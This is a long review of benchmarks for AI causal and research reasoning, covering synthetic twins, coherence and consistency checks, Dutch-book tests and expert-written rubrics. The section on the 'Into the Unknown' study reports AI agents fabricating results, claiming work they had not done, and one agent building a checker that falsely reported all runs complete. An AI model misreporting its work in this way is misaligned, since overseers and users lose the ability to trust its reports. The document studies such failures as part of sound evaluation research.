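Evaluators who generate the data themselves know what causes what, so they can tell which conclusions are wrong. Du, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Ice Cream Doesn't Cause Drowning*, simulated 75 datasets with known causal structures, each containing a trap such as Simpson's paradox. In a separate illustration, they gave models simulated data about a drink with a known effect on health and changed only the drink's name. GPT-4o and Gemini 2.0 Flash concluded that the drink was good for health when called HealthPlus and bad when called UltraSugar, whatever the data showed.

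The main test uses five versions of each question. For Simpson's paradox, the easiest version names the confounder and includes an instruction to adjust for it, while the hardest asks only whether the treatment affects the outcome. GPT-4o graded the answers against hidden rubrics, and its scores differed from those of human graders by an average of 11% of the available marks. The best model, OpenAI's o4-mini, averaged 43% when it could write code. Without code, its score fell from 61% on the easiest versions to 18% on the hardest.

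Newer models would probably do better, but the drop shows how much a carefully specified question can help a model. Part of the drop may instead come from models losing marks on the bare question for leaving out details that the easier versions request.

Simulated problems can be quite unlike real research. In CausalVerify, Zhang and colleagues try to get around this by giving real studies a synthetic twin: an artificial dataset with the same design as the original study but a different effect. The test works as follows:

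1. The benchmark's makers record the design of a published study in a structured form, including its estimand, comparison group, timing and assumptions.
2. A program generates data with the same structure, such as the same kind of cutoff or instrument. It draws the size and direction of the effect at random, so remembering the published result does not help.
3. The model reads a description of the research question, data and setting that does not name the method. It commits to a design before it sees any data, and the system stores a digital fingerprint of that design.
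4. In a new session, the model receives its own design and a list of the columns in the dataset. It writes a program, which the system runs on 20 versions of the data.
5. The benchmark's own program analyses the same 20 datasets and produces a reference estimate for each, against which the system compares the model's estimates.

The reference is the estimate that the chosen method gives on that dataset. Random noise usually makes this estimate differ a little from the effect built into the simulation, so grading against the estimate does not penalize a model for that noise.

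Zhang and colleagues score four layers separately, because success at one does not guarantee success at the next.

| Layer | What the model has to do |
|---|---|
| Method recognition | Name the right family of research design |
| Design specification | Specify the estimand, variables and comparisons correctly |
| Execution | Write a program that runs |
| Recovery | Produce an estimate close enough to the reference |

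The benchmark also has 100 simulated problems that are not based on real studies. Seven models wrote 700 analyses of these problems, and 426 ran. Of these, 66 (15.5%) failed verification, 40 because the estimate was too far from the reference and 26 because the output contained no usable estimate. An older Kimi model from Moonshot produced 35 of the 66 failures. The other six models had a combined failure rate of about 8%.

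Reading the answers for the direction of the effect would have been a poor way to find the failures. A simple keyword check matched the true direction in 68% of the correct analyses and 60% of the incorrect ones. A capable reader might do better than keywords, but could not tell from a plausible direction alone whether the size of the effect was right.

In the test with 23 pairs of real studies and twins, nine models recovered both the estimate and its standard error on 15.0% of the datasets. When Zhang and colleagues replaced each model's design with the reference design, recovery rose to 51.5%. The replacement also included instructions, such as which units to use and how to calculate the standard error, so the gain did not come only from a better choice of design.

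The other 48.5% seem to be mostly coding failures. Where a model's programs ran under both designs, the reference design raised recovery from 35.9% to 98.5%. Each model had one attempt, a limited reply length and only a few permitted software libraries. An analyst who could fix a crash and try again would probably recover many of the missing estimates.

### A wrong estimate that looks right

A reference estimate can reveal wrong answers from programs that run. One of the four tasks in an early prototype of CausalVerify used a regression-discontinuity design, with a reference estimate of 1.428. All nine models wrote programs that ran, but only six recovered the reference. GPT-4o and a DeepSeek model both reported 5.075.

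The relative error is the distance from the reference divided by the reference:

|5.075 − 1.428| / 1.428 ≈ 2.55

CausalVerify's default tolerance for its simulated problems is 0.50, so estimates between about 0.71 and 2.14 would pass. The two models' answer was far outside that range, at about three and a half times too large.

Both models had made the same mistake of running a standard software package for this design on data cut down to a narrow range around the cutoff, which left only about 21 effective observations. The method was appropriate, the program ran, and the result looked like an ordinary estimate. Only the comparison with the reference estimate showed that they were wrong.

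### Objections to a single reference

Many-analyst studies suggest that competent people could analyse the same data differently and get different estimates. Zhang and colleagues reply that they are testing whether a model recovers a stated target. They do not present their reference as the only correct analysis, and someone else could defend a different target. This is a good reply when the question specifies the target well enough for the model to know what to estimate, as it did in the regression-discontinuity example.

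It is less convincing where the question leaves choices open, as Zhang and colleagues' own results show. Language-model agents compared 187 proposed designs with the references and found only 23 (12%) without a critical mismatch. When Zhang and colleagues discounted mismatches over details that the model could not have worked out from the description, the number of acceptable designs rose to 140 (75%). They decided to do this after reading the verdicts, though without knowing which model had written which design, and they draw no conclusion from the 75% figure. Still, the sixfold change shows that marking a design against a key can involve as much judgment as marking an essay.

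The references may also favour certain models. Agents from Anthropic's Claude family built them under the authors' supervision, and the two Claude models in the test recovered the most estimates when given the reference designs. Without those two, the reference design still raised recovery from 9.3% to 39.4%, so the main finding doesn't depend on them. However, Zhang and colleagues later built six more pairs. They had fixed every instruction in advance for two of these, and on those two only the Claude models improved. They say they cannot tell whether the Claude models were more capable or shared habits with the agents that built the references.

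The default tolerance of 50% is also easy to criticize. At the school, where revision raises the pass rate by 10 points, any estimate from 5 to 15 would count as correct. Zhang and colleagues reply that the models rank in the same order at every tolerance they tried from 10% to 100%. Of the analyses that run, 27.2% fail at the strictest tolerance and 14.1% at the loosest.

This shows that the ranking is stable and that some failures are too large to blame on a strict threshold, but 15.5% is still not a reliable estimate of how often analyses that run are wrong. While developing the benchmark, Zhang and colleagues changed the scoring method after collecting most of the outputs, and the failure rate fell from 56.1% to 33.1% and then to 15.5%. They had good reasons for the changes, such as no longer penalising models for random noise, but the figure depends heavily on how one decides that an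 estimate is right.

Having a single reference also makes the tolerance hard to choose. A wider tolerance passes more analysts who made different, reasonable choices, but it also passes estimates that are too inaccurate for many practical decisions. For the studies with twins, Zhang and colleagues use a narrower tolerance and require the estimate to be within half a standard error of the reference. For the larger effects built into the twins, that is roughly 8% to 20% of the effect. The narrower tolerance is easier to justify in these studies when the model has the reference design and has been told exactly which analysis to carry out.

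CausalVerify starts after someone has chosen the question, obtained the data and described the setting, so a better reference or tolerance would not make it test those stages. At the school, a model could estimate the effect of revision perfectly without noticing that class size matters more or that the records are too poor to use. Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that a model could excel on their benchmark and still fail at those earlier stages. CausalVerify can therefore help a developer check whether a model carries out a specified analysis correctly, but using its scores to predict how well the model would choose what to study requires separate evidence that the two abilities are correlated.

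## Checking an explanation for coherence and consistency

Some questions, such as "What if smartphones had never been widely adopted?", lose their point when an evaluator narrows them to a fixed answer. Nobody can observe what would have happened, so one good answer might describe a slower spread of the mobile internet and another a different portable device taking over. People who favour checking for coherence argue that a grader can still examine how each answer reaches its conclusion. The answer should state each causal step, get the direction of cause and effect right, keep to the premise and be consistent with the model's other claims. An answer that fails to do this is poor regardless of what would really have happened.

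Checking for coherence and consistency does not require a grader who knows the truth. This makes it useful for long-range forecasts, and it would become more useful if models came to forecast better than the people grading them, as *Consistency Checks for Language Model Forecasters* (Paleka, Sudhir and colleagues, 2024) points out. Some tests examine a single explanation, while others compare a model's answers to several related questions.

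### Turning an explanation into a graph

In *The Illusion of What If*, Wang, Du and colleagues (2026) built WhatIfBench, a set of 220 what-if questions, to test single explanations. They collected 611 candidates from sources such as the xkcd What If site and the AlternateHistory forum, and kept those with a clear premise and a substantial chain of consequences. The final set has 113 questions on science and technology, 79 on history and society, and 28 that mix the two.

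The model answers in ordinary prose, and GPT-5.4 then grades the response as follows:

1. It splits the response into short claims and labels the relations between them, such as cause, contrast or background. This produces a graph of the causal links that the response asserts, which may differ from those in the real world.
2. It gives a yes-or-no verdict on whether the text supports each causal link. Both claims must appear in the response, and the wording must make the connection and its direction clear without help from outside knowledge. The default verdict is no.
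3. It calculates the Process Metric, which is the share of causal links that the text supports.
4. It scores the response from 1 to 10 on each of several criteria written for that question. The average, divided by 10, is the Rubric Metric.
5. The final score is the average of the two metrics.

The rubric is meant to catch omissions that a check of the stated links would miss. One question is what would have happened if American women had flown combat missions in the Second World War. A sample response predicted a modest military benefit and a larger effect on women's rights. It scored 3, 5, 6, 6 and 5 on the five criteria, so its Rubric Metric was 25/50, or 0.5. It got the 3 because it didn't explain what earlier change would have led the United States to let women fly in combat.

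### Results and reliability

All six models that Wang and colleagues tested were far from a perfect score of 100.

| Model | Process Metric | Rubric Metric | Final score |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 65.94 | 63.31 | 64.62 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 63.39 | 54.82 | 59.11 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 60.43 | 52.24 | 56.33 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 55.78 | 54.50 | 55.12 |
| Qwen3-Max | 58.07 | 46.45 | 52.26 |
| GLM-5.1 | 54.07 | 49.92 | 51.99 |

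Every model had a higher Process Metric on science and technology than on history and society. For GPT-5.5, the figures were 73 and 57.

Wang and colleagues also sorted weak responses, those scoring below 60, into overlapping types of failure. The most common type for every model was a causal gap, meaning an unsupported link or a missing step. It appeared in 49% of GPT-5.5's weak responses and 70% of DeepSeek's. Broken chains of consequences affected 37–55% of weak responses, depending on the model, and too little detail about mechanisms affected 19–57%. Between 15% and 39% drifted from the premise, and 16–55% failed to meet the question's criteria. Because these labels are based on the scores and the judge's stated reasons, they show where responses lost marks but are not independent evidence about how the models reason.

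The scores also depend on how accurately GPT-5.4 extracts claims and links from the responses. In three human audits of the graphs, at least 98.7% of the extracted claims were valid, but only 88.7–92.3% of the links were, so a response could lose marks for a link it doesn't contain.

The low Process Metrics are somewhat puzzling given the audits. GPT-5.4 is supposed to extract only links that the response expresses, so most should pass when it checks them against the same response. The auditors accepted 93–95% of the causal relations, but GPT-5.4, as the judge, rejected between a third and nearly half of the links on average. The most likely explanation is that the judge applied a stricter standard, since it was instructed to reject any link that the text leaves implicit. If so, a low score may sometimes mean only that the response did not state an obvious step.

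Changing the prompt can also change the Process Metric substantially. When Wang and colleagues gave GPT-5.5 a prompt designed for causal reasoning, the metric rose from 57 to 68 on history and society but fell from 73 to 64 on science and technology. Small gaps between models on one type of question are therefore weak evidence that the models differ in causal reasoning.

The overall scores are more reliable. Their correlation with human scores was 0.83, compared with 0.94 between humans. Responses that only restated the question scored about 6 out of 100, and asking for longer or shorter responses changed GPT-5.5's score by no more than a point. Claude Sonnet 5 ranked the six models in the same order as GPT-5.4, with final scores that differed by 0.6 points on average, which is some evidence that GPT-5.4 didn't favour another OpenAI model. These checks suggest that the method is a reasonable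 substitute for human graders who are looking for the same qualities, but they don't test whether the explanations are true.

### How a false link earns full credit

Suppose someone asks what would happen if the Moon vanished, and a model gives an explanation with five causal links.

| Link | Does the text support it? | Is it true? |
|---|---|---|
| No Moon, so the tides shrink | Yes | Yes |
| Smaller tides, so less shore is exposed at low water | Yes | Yes |
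| No Moon, so nights are darker | Yes | Yes |
| No Moon, so the Earth drifts away from the Sun | Yes | No |
| Darker nights, so owls catch less prey | No, the response mentions both but does not connect them | Perhaps |

The Process Metric is 4/5, or 0.8. The claim about the Sun is false, but it earns the same credit as the claim about the tides because the response states it clearly. If the response had left out the owls, it would have scored 4/4, or 1, even with the false link.

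The rubric gives some protection, because the judge's instructions cap the average criterion score at 6 out of 10 for a response with a major factual error. But even if the judge noticed the error, the response could get a final score of (0.8 + 0.6)/2 = 0.7, or 70 out of 100, which is higher than GPT-5.5's average. Wang and colleagues acknowledge that the Process Metric measures coherence within a response and cannot show whether its causal claims are true.

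An evaluator could ask the judge to check the truth of each link as well. The judge would then have to distinguish real explanations from pairs of true statements on the same subject. *CLEAR-3K* (Liu, Baraniuk and Sonkar, 2025) tested this skill in 21 open models, using about 3,000 school questions. One question pairs the fact that the cerebellum coordinates movement with the fact that the medulla controls coughing, but the second fact doesn't explain the first. When both statements were true, a 70-billion-parameter Llama model accepted 85% of the real explanations but rejected only 64% of the pairs in which one statement didn't explain the other.

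Today's judge models are much stronger and would probably do better. But Liu and colleagues could take their answers from textbooks, which isn't possible for questions like what would have happened without smartphones. A judge can check a what-if explanation against known science and history, but many of the explanation's causal links will involve events that never took place.

### Consistency between separate answers

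A model can give a coherent explanation in one conversation and contradict it in the next. *Introducing the Conceptual Reasoning Index* (Cooper, Oesterheld et al., 2026) uses a benchmark called ACCoRD to look for such contradictions. It covers subjects such as philosophy and the risks of advanced AI, where evidence is scarce and people have to rely heavily on argument. Separate copies of a model give probabilities or rank options, and the benchmark checks whether their answers together satisfy logical constraints. Language models generated nearly 14,000 of these constraints, of 18 types. Cooper and colleagues checked and approved 567, and only those count towards their overall index of conceptual reasoning.

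One constraint is that the probability of A and B together cannot exceed the probability of A. At the school, for example, a model might give a probability of 0.5 that daily revision raises the pass rate, and 0.6 that it does so by improving recall. The second claim includes the first, so it cannot be more likely. A grader who knows nothing about the school can still tell that at least one of the numbers is wrong.

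In August 2026, the best models still scored well below 100 on ACCoRD, where 100 means perfect consistency. Cooper and colleagues treat a model's inconsistent answers on a subject as a reason not to trust its reasoning about that subject by default.

Some of the rules are easy to satisfy without knowing anything. A model could answer 0.5 to every question, with these results:

| Rule | With every answer at 0.5 | Satisfied? |
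|---|---|---|
| P(A and B) ≤ P(A) | 0.5 ≤ 0.5 | Yes |
| P(A) + P(not A) = 1 | 0.5 + 0.5 = 1 | Yes |
| P(A or B) = P(A) + P(B) − P(A and B) | 0.5 = 0.5 + 0.5 − 0.5 | Yes |
| P(A) + P(B) + P(C) = 1, where exactly one must happen | 0.5 + 0.5 + 0.5 = 1.5 | No |
| P(A and B) = P(A) × P(B given A) | 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.25, not 0.5 | No |

A model that answers 0.5 to every question satisfies the third rule, inclusion-exclusion. Its answers fail when it is asked for the probabilities of three exclusive and exhaustive outcomes, such as a win, a draw and a loss, because they add up to 1.5 instead of 1. Paleka and colleagues tested forecasts against ten rules, and a constant 0.5 satisfies seven of them.

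In *Revealed Rationality*, Andrews (2026) uses a theorem of the statistician Bruno de Finetti to propose a way to check stated probabilities against all the rules of probability at once. The test treats each probability as the price of a bet that pays 1 if the event happens. The probabilities are consistent if and only if no combination of bets at those prices guarantees a profit. Such a combination is called a Dutch book, and the size of the guaranteed profit measures the inconsistency.

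Andrews and Sarkar (2026), in *Dutch Books for Language Models*, give an example from forecasts of stock returns. A model gave a probability of 0.4000 that a return would fall in one range, 0.3833 that it would fall in the next, and 0.8167 that it would fall in either. The last probability should equal the sum of the first two, which is 0.7833. A trader could buy a bet on each of the two ranges, sell a bet on the combined range, and keep the difference of 0.0334 whatever the stock did. That is a profit of about 1.1% of the total stake across the three bets.

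Across 15 models, the average guaranteed profit ranged from 0.2% to 20% of the stake. Irrelevant remarks in the prompt could raise it about tenfold. When Andrews and Sarkar put all 14 questions about a stock to the most consistent model in a single prompt, the inconsistency almost disappeared. A tester therefore has to ask the questions in separate sessions, because a model given them together can adjust its answers to fit each other.

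### Whether consistent models are more accurate

*Clarifying the relationship between coherence and accuracy in probability judgments* (Zhu, Newall and colleagues, 2022) gives mathematical reasons to expect some link between consistency and accuracy. Perfectly accurate probabilities are always consistent. For any inconsistent set of probabilities, some consistent set will be more accurate whatever happens.

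The guaranteed gain can be very small, though. Suppose a forecaster gives each of the two candidates in an election a 60% chance. The squared errors will add up to 0.4² + 0.6² = 0.52, whoever wins. Changing both forecasts to 50% removes the contradiction but reduces the total only to 0.50. A better-informed forecaster who gave the winner 90% and the loser 10% would have a total of 0.02.

Earlier studies of doctors and economists had found no clear link between consistency and accuracy. Zhu and colleagues tested for one in 268 people, from poker novices to experts, who estimated how often various combinations of cards or coloured balls would come up. They compared each person's consistency on one set of questions with their accuracy on another, so that the same errors could not affect both measures. Most of the correlations were significantly positive in all three groups, and none was significantly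 negative.

Across language models, the correlation between inconsistency and forecasting error depends heavily on the consistency rule. Paleka and colleagues compared forecasters' inconsistency with their later errors on two sets of questions, one from prediction markets and one based on news articles. For the two rules about conditional probabilities, which a forecaster that always answers 0.5 would break, the correlations were between 0.71 and 0.92 on their main measure of inconsistency. For the rule that P(A) and P(not A) must sum to 1, the correlation was 0.60 on the market questions but −0.36 on the news questions.

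Andrews and Sarkar also found that more consistent models tended to be more accurate, with a rank correlation of 0.91. But accuracy varied little between models, even though guaranteed profit varied a hundredfold. The average squared error ranged from 0.197 to 0.216, while answering 0.5 every time would give 0.25.

These correlations do not show that consistency makes forecasts more accurate, because general ability could improve both. Paleka and colleagues directly adjusted GPT-4o mini's forecasts so that they contradicted one another less. The adjusted forecasts followed the rules used to adjust them more closely, but they did not reliably become more accurate or follow other rules better. The experiment covered only one small model and a few rules, but it suggests that a developer could raise a consistency score without making the forecasts more accurate.

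Pal, Kitanovski and colleagues (2025), in *Incoherent Beliefs & Inconsistent Actions in Large Language Models*, asked seven models, including GPT-4o and Gemini 2.5 Pro, for probabilities and then had them bet on the same questions. None of the models bet more than 79% of the time on the side that its own probabilities favoured. A model's performance on the questions did not reliably predict whether its bets would match its stated probabilities.

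Enforcing consistency did help in another experiment by Pal and colleagues, in which models estimated the chance that a patient had diabetes before and after seeing further measurements. The researchers also calculated what the second estimate should have been, given the model's other answers. For every model except GPT-4o, the calculated estimate predicted the diagnosis better than the model's own. Whether removing a contradiction improves accuracy may therefore depend on which of the conflicting answers was wrong.

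### What a consistency test can rule out

A tester can also check a model's answers to causal questions for consistency. At the school, the tester could ask the model in one session what the pass rate would be if every student revised daily. In other sessions, the tester could ask what share of students are keen, and what share of daily revisers pass among keen students and among the rest. If the model answers 0.5, 0.90 and 0.60 to these later questions, its answers imply a pass rate of 0.75 if every student revised daily. If it answered 0.84 to the first question, which is the pass rate among students who happen to revise daily, at least one of its answers is wrong.

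*Latent Coherence* (Potash, 2026) applied tests of this type to seven recent models. When given a table of counts, the models almost always passed the causal version. They contradicted themselves more when they had to infer something from written records, such as whether a news source was careful, though some were still quite consistent. Across all items with an unstated variable, GPT-6.1 Sol's direct answers differed from those implied by its other answers by an average of only 1.5 percentage points.

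Potash knew the true probabilities, so he could also check whether contradictions pointed to errors. In every model, larger contradictions went with larger errors (correlations between 0.40 and 0.62). This is partly arithmetic, because if two estimates of the same quantity are far apart, at least one must be far from the truth, though the contradiction alone isn't enough to tell which. When Gemini 3.8 Flash's answers conflicted, the direct answer was usually further from the truth, while for Claude Haiku 5.5 the implied answer had the larger average error.

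Agreement between two answers is only limited evidence that either is right. Even when the direct and implied answers nearly matched, the average error in the direct answers was equivalent to about 5 to 10 percentage points for a probability near 50%, depending on the model.

Answers that pass the full Dutch-book test don't contradict each other, though further questions might still expose a contradiction. As Andrews explains, passing shows only that some set of beliefs fits all the answers, and those beliefs may be terrible. A forecaster who was certain that every stock price would rise by exactly 150% would pass.

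Causal answers can also agree because they share a mistake. A model that overlooked parents' help at the school could give 0.75 as its direct answer. Its answers about keen students and other students could also imply 0.75, so comparing the two figures would not reveal the missing confounder.

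## Scoring answers against criteria written by experts

Rubrics are useful because experts who cannot write down the one right answer can often say what any good answer must contain and which mistakes would spoil it. For example, a model that overlooks parents' help at the school can still give answers that agree with one another, but a statistician would notice the omission, even without knowing whether revision raises the pass rate. Under a rubric, two answers that reach different conclusions can both score well.

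### HealthBench and PaperBench

Two benchmarks from 2025 set the pattern for much of the later work. HealthBench tests models' responses in 5,000 health conversations. According to the survey *Reasoning LLMs in the Medical Domain* (2025), 262 physicians from 60 countries helped develop it, and physicians wrote the rubrics. *PRBench* (Akyürek, Gosai and colleagues, 2025) puts the number of criteria at 48,562, or about ten per conversation. Leading models doubled their average scores within a year, but the survey notes that their worst-case performance was still a third lower and that they remained unreliable in emergencies.

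In *PaperBench*, Starace, Jaffe and colleagues (2025) used rubrics to grade AI agents on a much longer task, replicating a machine-learning paper from scratch. They wrote a rubric for each of 20 papers with one of the paper's authors, which took several weeks per paper. Each rubric is a tree that splits the paper's main contributions into smaller requirements, until an expert could check each one in less than 15 minutes. The 20 trees end in 8,316 of these requirements, each graded pass or fail.

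The score of each branch is the weighted average of the scores directly below it. Suppose one branch has a weight of 3 and two equally weighted items, of which the agent passes one. Another branch has a weight of 1 and a single item, which the agent passes. The overall score is (3 × 0.5 + 1 × 1)/4, or 0.625. Some items concern only whether the code looks correct, others whether it ran, and others whether the results match the paper, so an agent can get partial credit for an incomplete replication. The best agent in early 2025 scored 21%.

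PaperBench has something close to an answer key, because the original paper reports the results that the agent should reproduce. Other benchmarks have applied rubrics to questions that have no such reference.

### How points become a score

Most rubrics give each criterion a weight, which is negative if the criterion describes a fault. The usual formula is:

score = max(0, points earned / positive points available)

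The points earned are the total after any deductions. Here is a small rubric for the revision question, applied to a response that discusses keenness but gives the wrong figure.

| Criterion | Weight | Does the response meet it? | Points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Names keenness as a confounder | +5 | Yes | 5 |
| Says which students the estimate applies to | +3 | No | 0 |
| Suggests a way to check for parents' help | +2 | Yes | 2 |
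| Presents the 28-point gap as the effect of revision | −4 | Yes | −4 |

The response nets 3 points out of a possible 10, so it scores 0.3. Without the mistake it would have scored 0.7. A response that met only the last criterion would get −0.4, which the formula raises to 0.

Benchmarks apply this floor at different stages. *Autorubric* (Rao and Callison-Burch, 2026), a software framework for rubric grading, applies it to each response. Akyürek and colleagues, who took their scoring from HealthBench, apply it only to a model's average over all questions. If a model gets 0.8 on one question and −0.4 on another, the same grader verdicts produce an average of 0.4 under the first method and 0.2 under the second.

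### Partial credit, general criteria and pass marks

A binary criterion allows only "met" or "not met", while a graded one has intermediate levels. *ResearchRubrics* (Sharma, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) allows half credit. If the response above had partly explained which students its estimate applies to, it would have gained 1.5 points and scored 0.45. The benchmark tests systems that search the web and write long reports, and the best one scored 67.7% with half credit and 61.5% without it. Half credit distinguishes a response that nearly meets a criterion from one that misses it completely, but graders must decide what counts as partial, and judge models agreed with people much less often when half credit was an option.

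Criteria can also be general or specific to a question. General ones, such as clarity or soundness, can be reused for any question, but the grader has to decide what soundness requires in each case. A specific criterion, such as naming keenness as a confounder, requires less expertise from the grader but more from the writer, who has to write new criteria for every question. *TutorCaseBench* (2026), which tests AI tutors, compromises by using rubrics that cover a category of student rather than a single case.

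The rule for combining criteria can matter more than the criteria themselves. Averaging gives partial credit, while a stricter benchmark may require a response to meet every criterion. If a response has a 95% chance of meeting each of 20 criteria, independently of the others, it has a 36% chance (0.95²⁰) of meeting all 20 and a 92% chance of meeting at least 18. The difference between the two rules is usually smaller in practice because real criteria are not independent, and a response that misunderstands the question will fail many at once. Still, models can meet nearly all the criteria on average even when none of them meets every one.

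### How three benchmarks built their rubrics

ResearchRubrics, PRBench and OpenAI's LifeSciBench all rely on people to write the criteria.

| | ResearchRubrics | PRBench | LifeSciBench |
|---|---|---|---|
| Subject | Research reports on everyday and technical topics | Law and finance | Life sciences |
| Questions | 101 | 1,100 | 750 |
| Criteria | 2,593 | 19,356 | 19,020 |
| Criteria per question, on average | 26 | 18 | 25 |
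| Writers | Three per question, in separate roles | 182 professionals | 173 scientists |

For ResearchRubrics, one person drafted the question and criteria, a second revised them with the first, and a third did a final independent check. The work took more than 2,800 hours, or over an hour per criterion. Sharma and colleagues did not let language models draft anything, because they worried that people reviewing a model's draft would stay too close to it. Their "experts" had a strong technical background and skill in designing tasks, but were not necessarily specialists in the subject of each question. Each criterion has a weight from −5 to +5. Criteria weighted 4 or 5 in either direction are mandatory, meaning that a response that fails one has a fundamental flaw. The rest are optional.

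PRBench has stricter requirements for the experts who write its criteria. Its legal writers hold a law degree, and its finance writers have a master's degree, a professional qualification or at least six years' experience. Each criterion should test one thing, duplicate no other, contain everything the grader needs, and be objective enough that most readers would give the same verdict. Other experts later reviewed the criteria and judged 93.9% of them justified. This supports the criteria that were included, but it is weaker evidence that the rubrics omit nothing important.

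For *LifeSciBench*, Liu, Ho and colleagues recruited scientists with doctorates and at least two years in the biotechnology or pharmaceutical industry. The tasks include interpreting results, designing experiments and deciding what to do next, and more than half come with files such as images or gene sequences. Every task went through at least two rounds of expert review, and a separate group of 453 reviewers then assessed the tasks. OpenAI's *Introducing LifeSciBench* (June 2026) reports that over 96% of this group agreed the tasks were realistic, scientifically grounded and useful for evaluation.

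A response passes a LifeSciBench task if it earns at least 70% of the points. The best of the five models tested, GPT-Rosalind, earned 57.6% of the points on average but passed only 36.1% of the tasks. On 109 tasks, it averaged at least half the points but passed less than a fifth of the time, usually because it missed a constraint or left a calculation incomplete.

The review process also limits what LifeSciBench can test, because each task needed either a verifiable answer or at least 90% agreement among experts in the field. The soccer question from the many-analyst studies would probably not have qualified. Rubrics built this way suit questions that can be answered well in different ways, but they tend to leave out questions on which experts disagree.

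### Research that nobody has done yet

Lee, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Into the Unknown*, applied rubrics to unanswered research questions. They recruited ten scientists, nearly all of whom work or have worked at US Department of Energy national laboratories. The scientists proposed 15 follow-ups to their own papers, in fields such as quantum computing, plasma physics and materials science. As far as they knew, nobody had published these follow-ups, and each would merit publication if done well. They also said what a follow-up paper would have to achieve.

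The goal of some projects is to beat an existing method, for example by reconstructing a function from fewer measurements. About half are more exploratory. In one of these, the question is how much hardware noise a quantum method can tolerate before its output fails, and the agent has to work out which experiments would answer it.

Each agent received the original paper, its code and data, and a full statement of the conditions. PaperBench hides its rubric from the agent, but here an agent could not fail merely by guessing wrongly what the graders wanted. It had no time limit, and Lee and colleagues restarted it up to five times if its work was incomplete. It then submitted a paper, the code behind it and the logs from its experiments. A judge model, GPT-6 Astra, checked three conditions separately:

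- integrity, meaning that the submission contains no fabricated or unverifiable claims, so that every number in the paper traces back to the logs, for example;
- completeness, meaning that the paper comes with all the required files and records;
- sufficiency, meaning that the work meets the scientist's conditions for success.

A valid submission has to pass every criterion under all three conditions. Nine agents each attempted all 15 projects, giving 135 submissions. None was valid, and 114 failed the integrity check. Lee and colleagues also report a looser rule, under which a submission passes a condition if it meets at least 90% of the criteria. The table shows their percentages as numbers of submissions out of 15 for each agent.

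| Agent | Integrity: all criteria | Integrity: 90% | Completeness: all criteria | Completeness: 90% | Sufficiency: all criteria | Sufficiency: 90% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 11 | 13 | 1 | 8 | 0 | 4 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 6 | 9 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 3 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 4 | 9 | 0 | 4 | 0 | 3 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 2 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Each of the other four | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
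| All 135 submissions | 21 | 31 | 1 | 15 | 0 | 12 |

These figures imply that at most eight submissions could have passed all three conditions under the 90% rule: four from GPT-6 Astra, three from Claude Opus 5.5 and one from GPT-5.6 Sol. GPT-6 Astra was also the judge, so a different grader needs to confirm its lead over the other agents.

### How much the zero means

The headline result partly reflects the strict rule. GPT-6 Astra passed 98% of the integrity criteria and 84% of those specific to the project. A submission with an 84% chance of passing each of 20 independent criteria would have only a 3% chance of passing them all. Some failures also concern records rather than science. In 128 submissions, required files, such as a timestamped plan written before the experiments, were missing or inadequate. But 120 submissions did not follow the required methods, 104 had inadequate analysis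 or explanation, and 83 missed the scientist's targets.

Some of those targets depend on how the research turns out. For the project on reconstructing functions, the best outcome requires a method that uses at most half as many measurements as each of the two existing methods, on at least four of five test functions. Nobody knows whether such a method exists. A criterion counts as passed only if it gets the highest rating, so an agent could do careful work and still fail the criterion because it found no such method.

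The rule is a less likely explanation for the integrity failures. Six of the nine agents had no submission that met even 90% of the integrity criteria, and a single invented result can ruin an otherwise sound paper. The most common problems were a mismatch between the paper and its code (90 submissions), numbers that contradicted the evidence (85) and claims of work the agent had not done (68).

Some of this can happen without any intention to deceive. Claude Fable 5 planned to test four types of model at each of two settings but scheduled them at only one. It then wrote a program to check its progress against the schedule instead of the plan. The program reported that all 41 runs were complete, although four planned experiments had never started. Lee and colleagues inspected the working records of 64 submissions and found that the agent had checked its own work too leniently in 58 of them.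 A grader who read only the finished paper could easily miss such errors, so it matters that this rubric also covers the code and logs.

### Good answers that nobody foresaw

Critics object that a rubric fixes what counts as good before anyone has seen the answers. *Creative Quality Alignment* (2026) makes this argument about creative writing, where a work may succeed in a way the evaluator never considered, and where adding up scores for separate qualities may not capture how they work together. Research has the same problem. If a rubric for the revision question gives most of its points for adjusting for keenness, a response that proposes a randomised trial could lose marks for not adjusting, even though randomisation removes the need to.

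Some of these failures come from badly written rubrics. *The Hitchhikers Guide to Rubric Quality Understanding and Enrichment* (2026) lists common faults, including requiring a particular tool when several would work and penalising reasonable caveats. Its example of a good rubric, for a program that reads a data file, gives points for reading the file correctly, whichever software library the program uses.

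Expert rubrics can have similar faults. A sample question from PRBench is about how a bank could keep enough liquid assets during a market shock without selling assets under pressure. One criterion, worth 10 points, requires four particular steps, so a response that names only three earns none of the points. This seems to conflict with PRBench's rule that each criterion should test one thing. Another criterion in the same rubric is more flexible because it accepts any two of six tactics for timing payments.

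Rubric writers can also allow for answers they did not foresee. *Grading Open-Text Legal Answers, from Law School Exams to Trustworthy Rubric Judges* (2026) recommends that studies of model-written rubrics treat the expert's version as a reference, not the only right answer. Someone then has to examine each departure from the expert's version before counting it as an error. This is fairer, but it loses some of the speed and consistency that make rubrics attractive.

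### Coverage instead of insight

A rubric with many small items can favour a response that mentions everything over one that picks out what matters. In a sample task from LifeSciBench, the model receives data on gene activity in a slice of a cervical tumour and must recommend the one or two most promising targeted therapies. The rubric has 76 points. A response that gets all 30 points for analysing the tissue, recommends only the drug aimed at a protein called NECTIN4, and adds the expected caution about another type of treatment would earn 47 points, or 62%. It would fail, even though the task allows a single recommendation. Also recommending the drug aimed at a second protein, HER3, would bring the total to 61 points, or 80%. Naming three other proteins as possible targets, without recommending any of them, would add 9 more.

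This is one task out of 750, but it went through the same expert review as the others, including a check that the rubric did not add requirements missing from the question. *FinAutoRubric* (2026), which compares expert and model-written rubrics in finance, also describes how some expert rubrics in one benchmark list many facts not requested in the question.

Longer reports tended to score higher in ResearchRubrics, with correlations of about 0.24 to 0.28 for two of the three systems. Sharma and colleagues think this mostly reflects the extra information in longer reports. They acknowledge that ruling out a bias towards length would take an experiment that varies a report's length but not its content.

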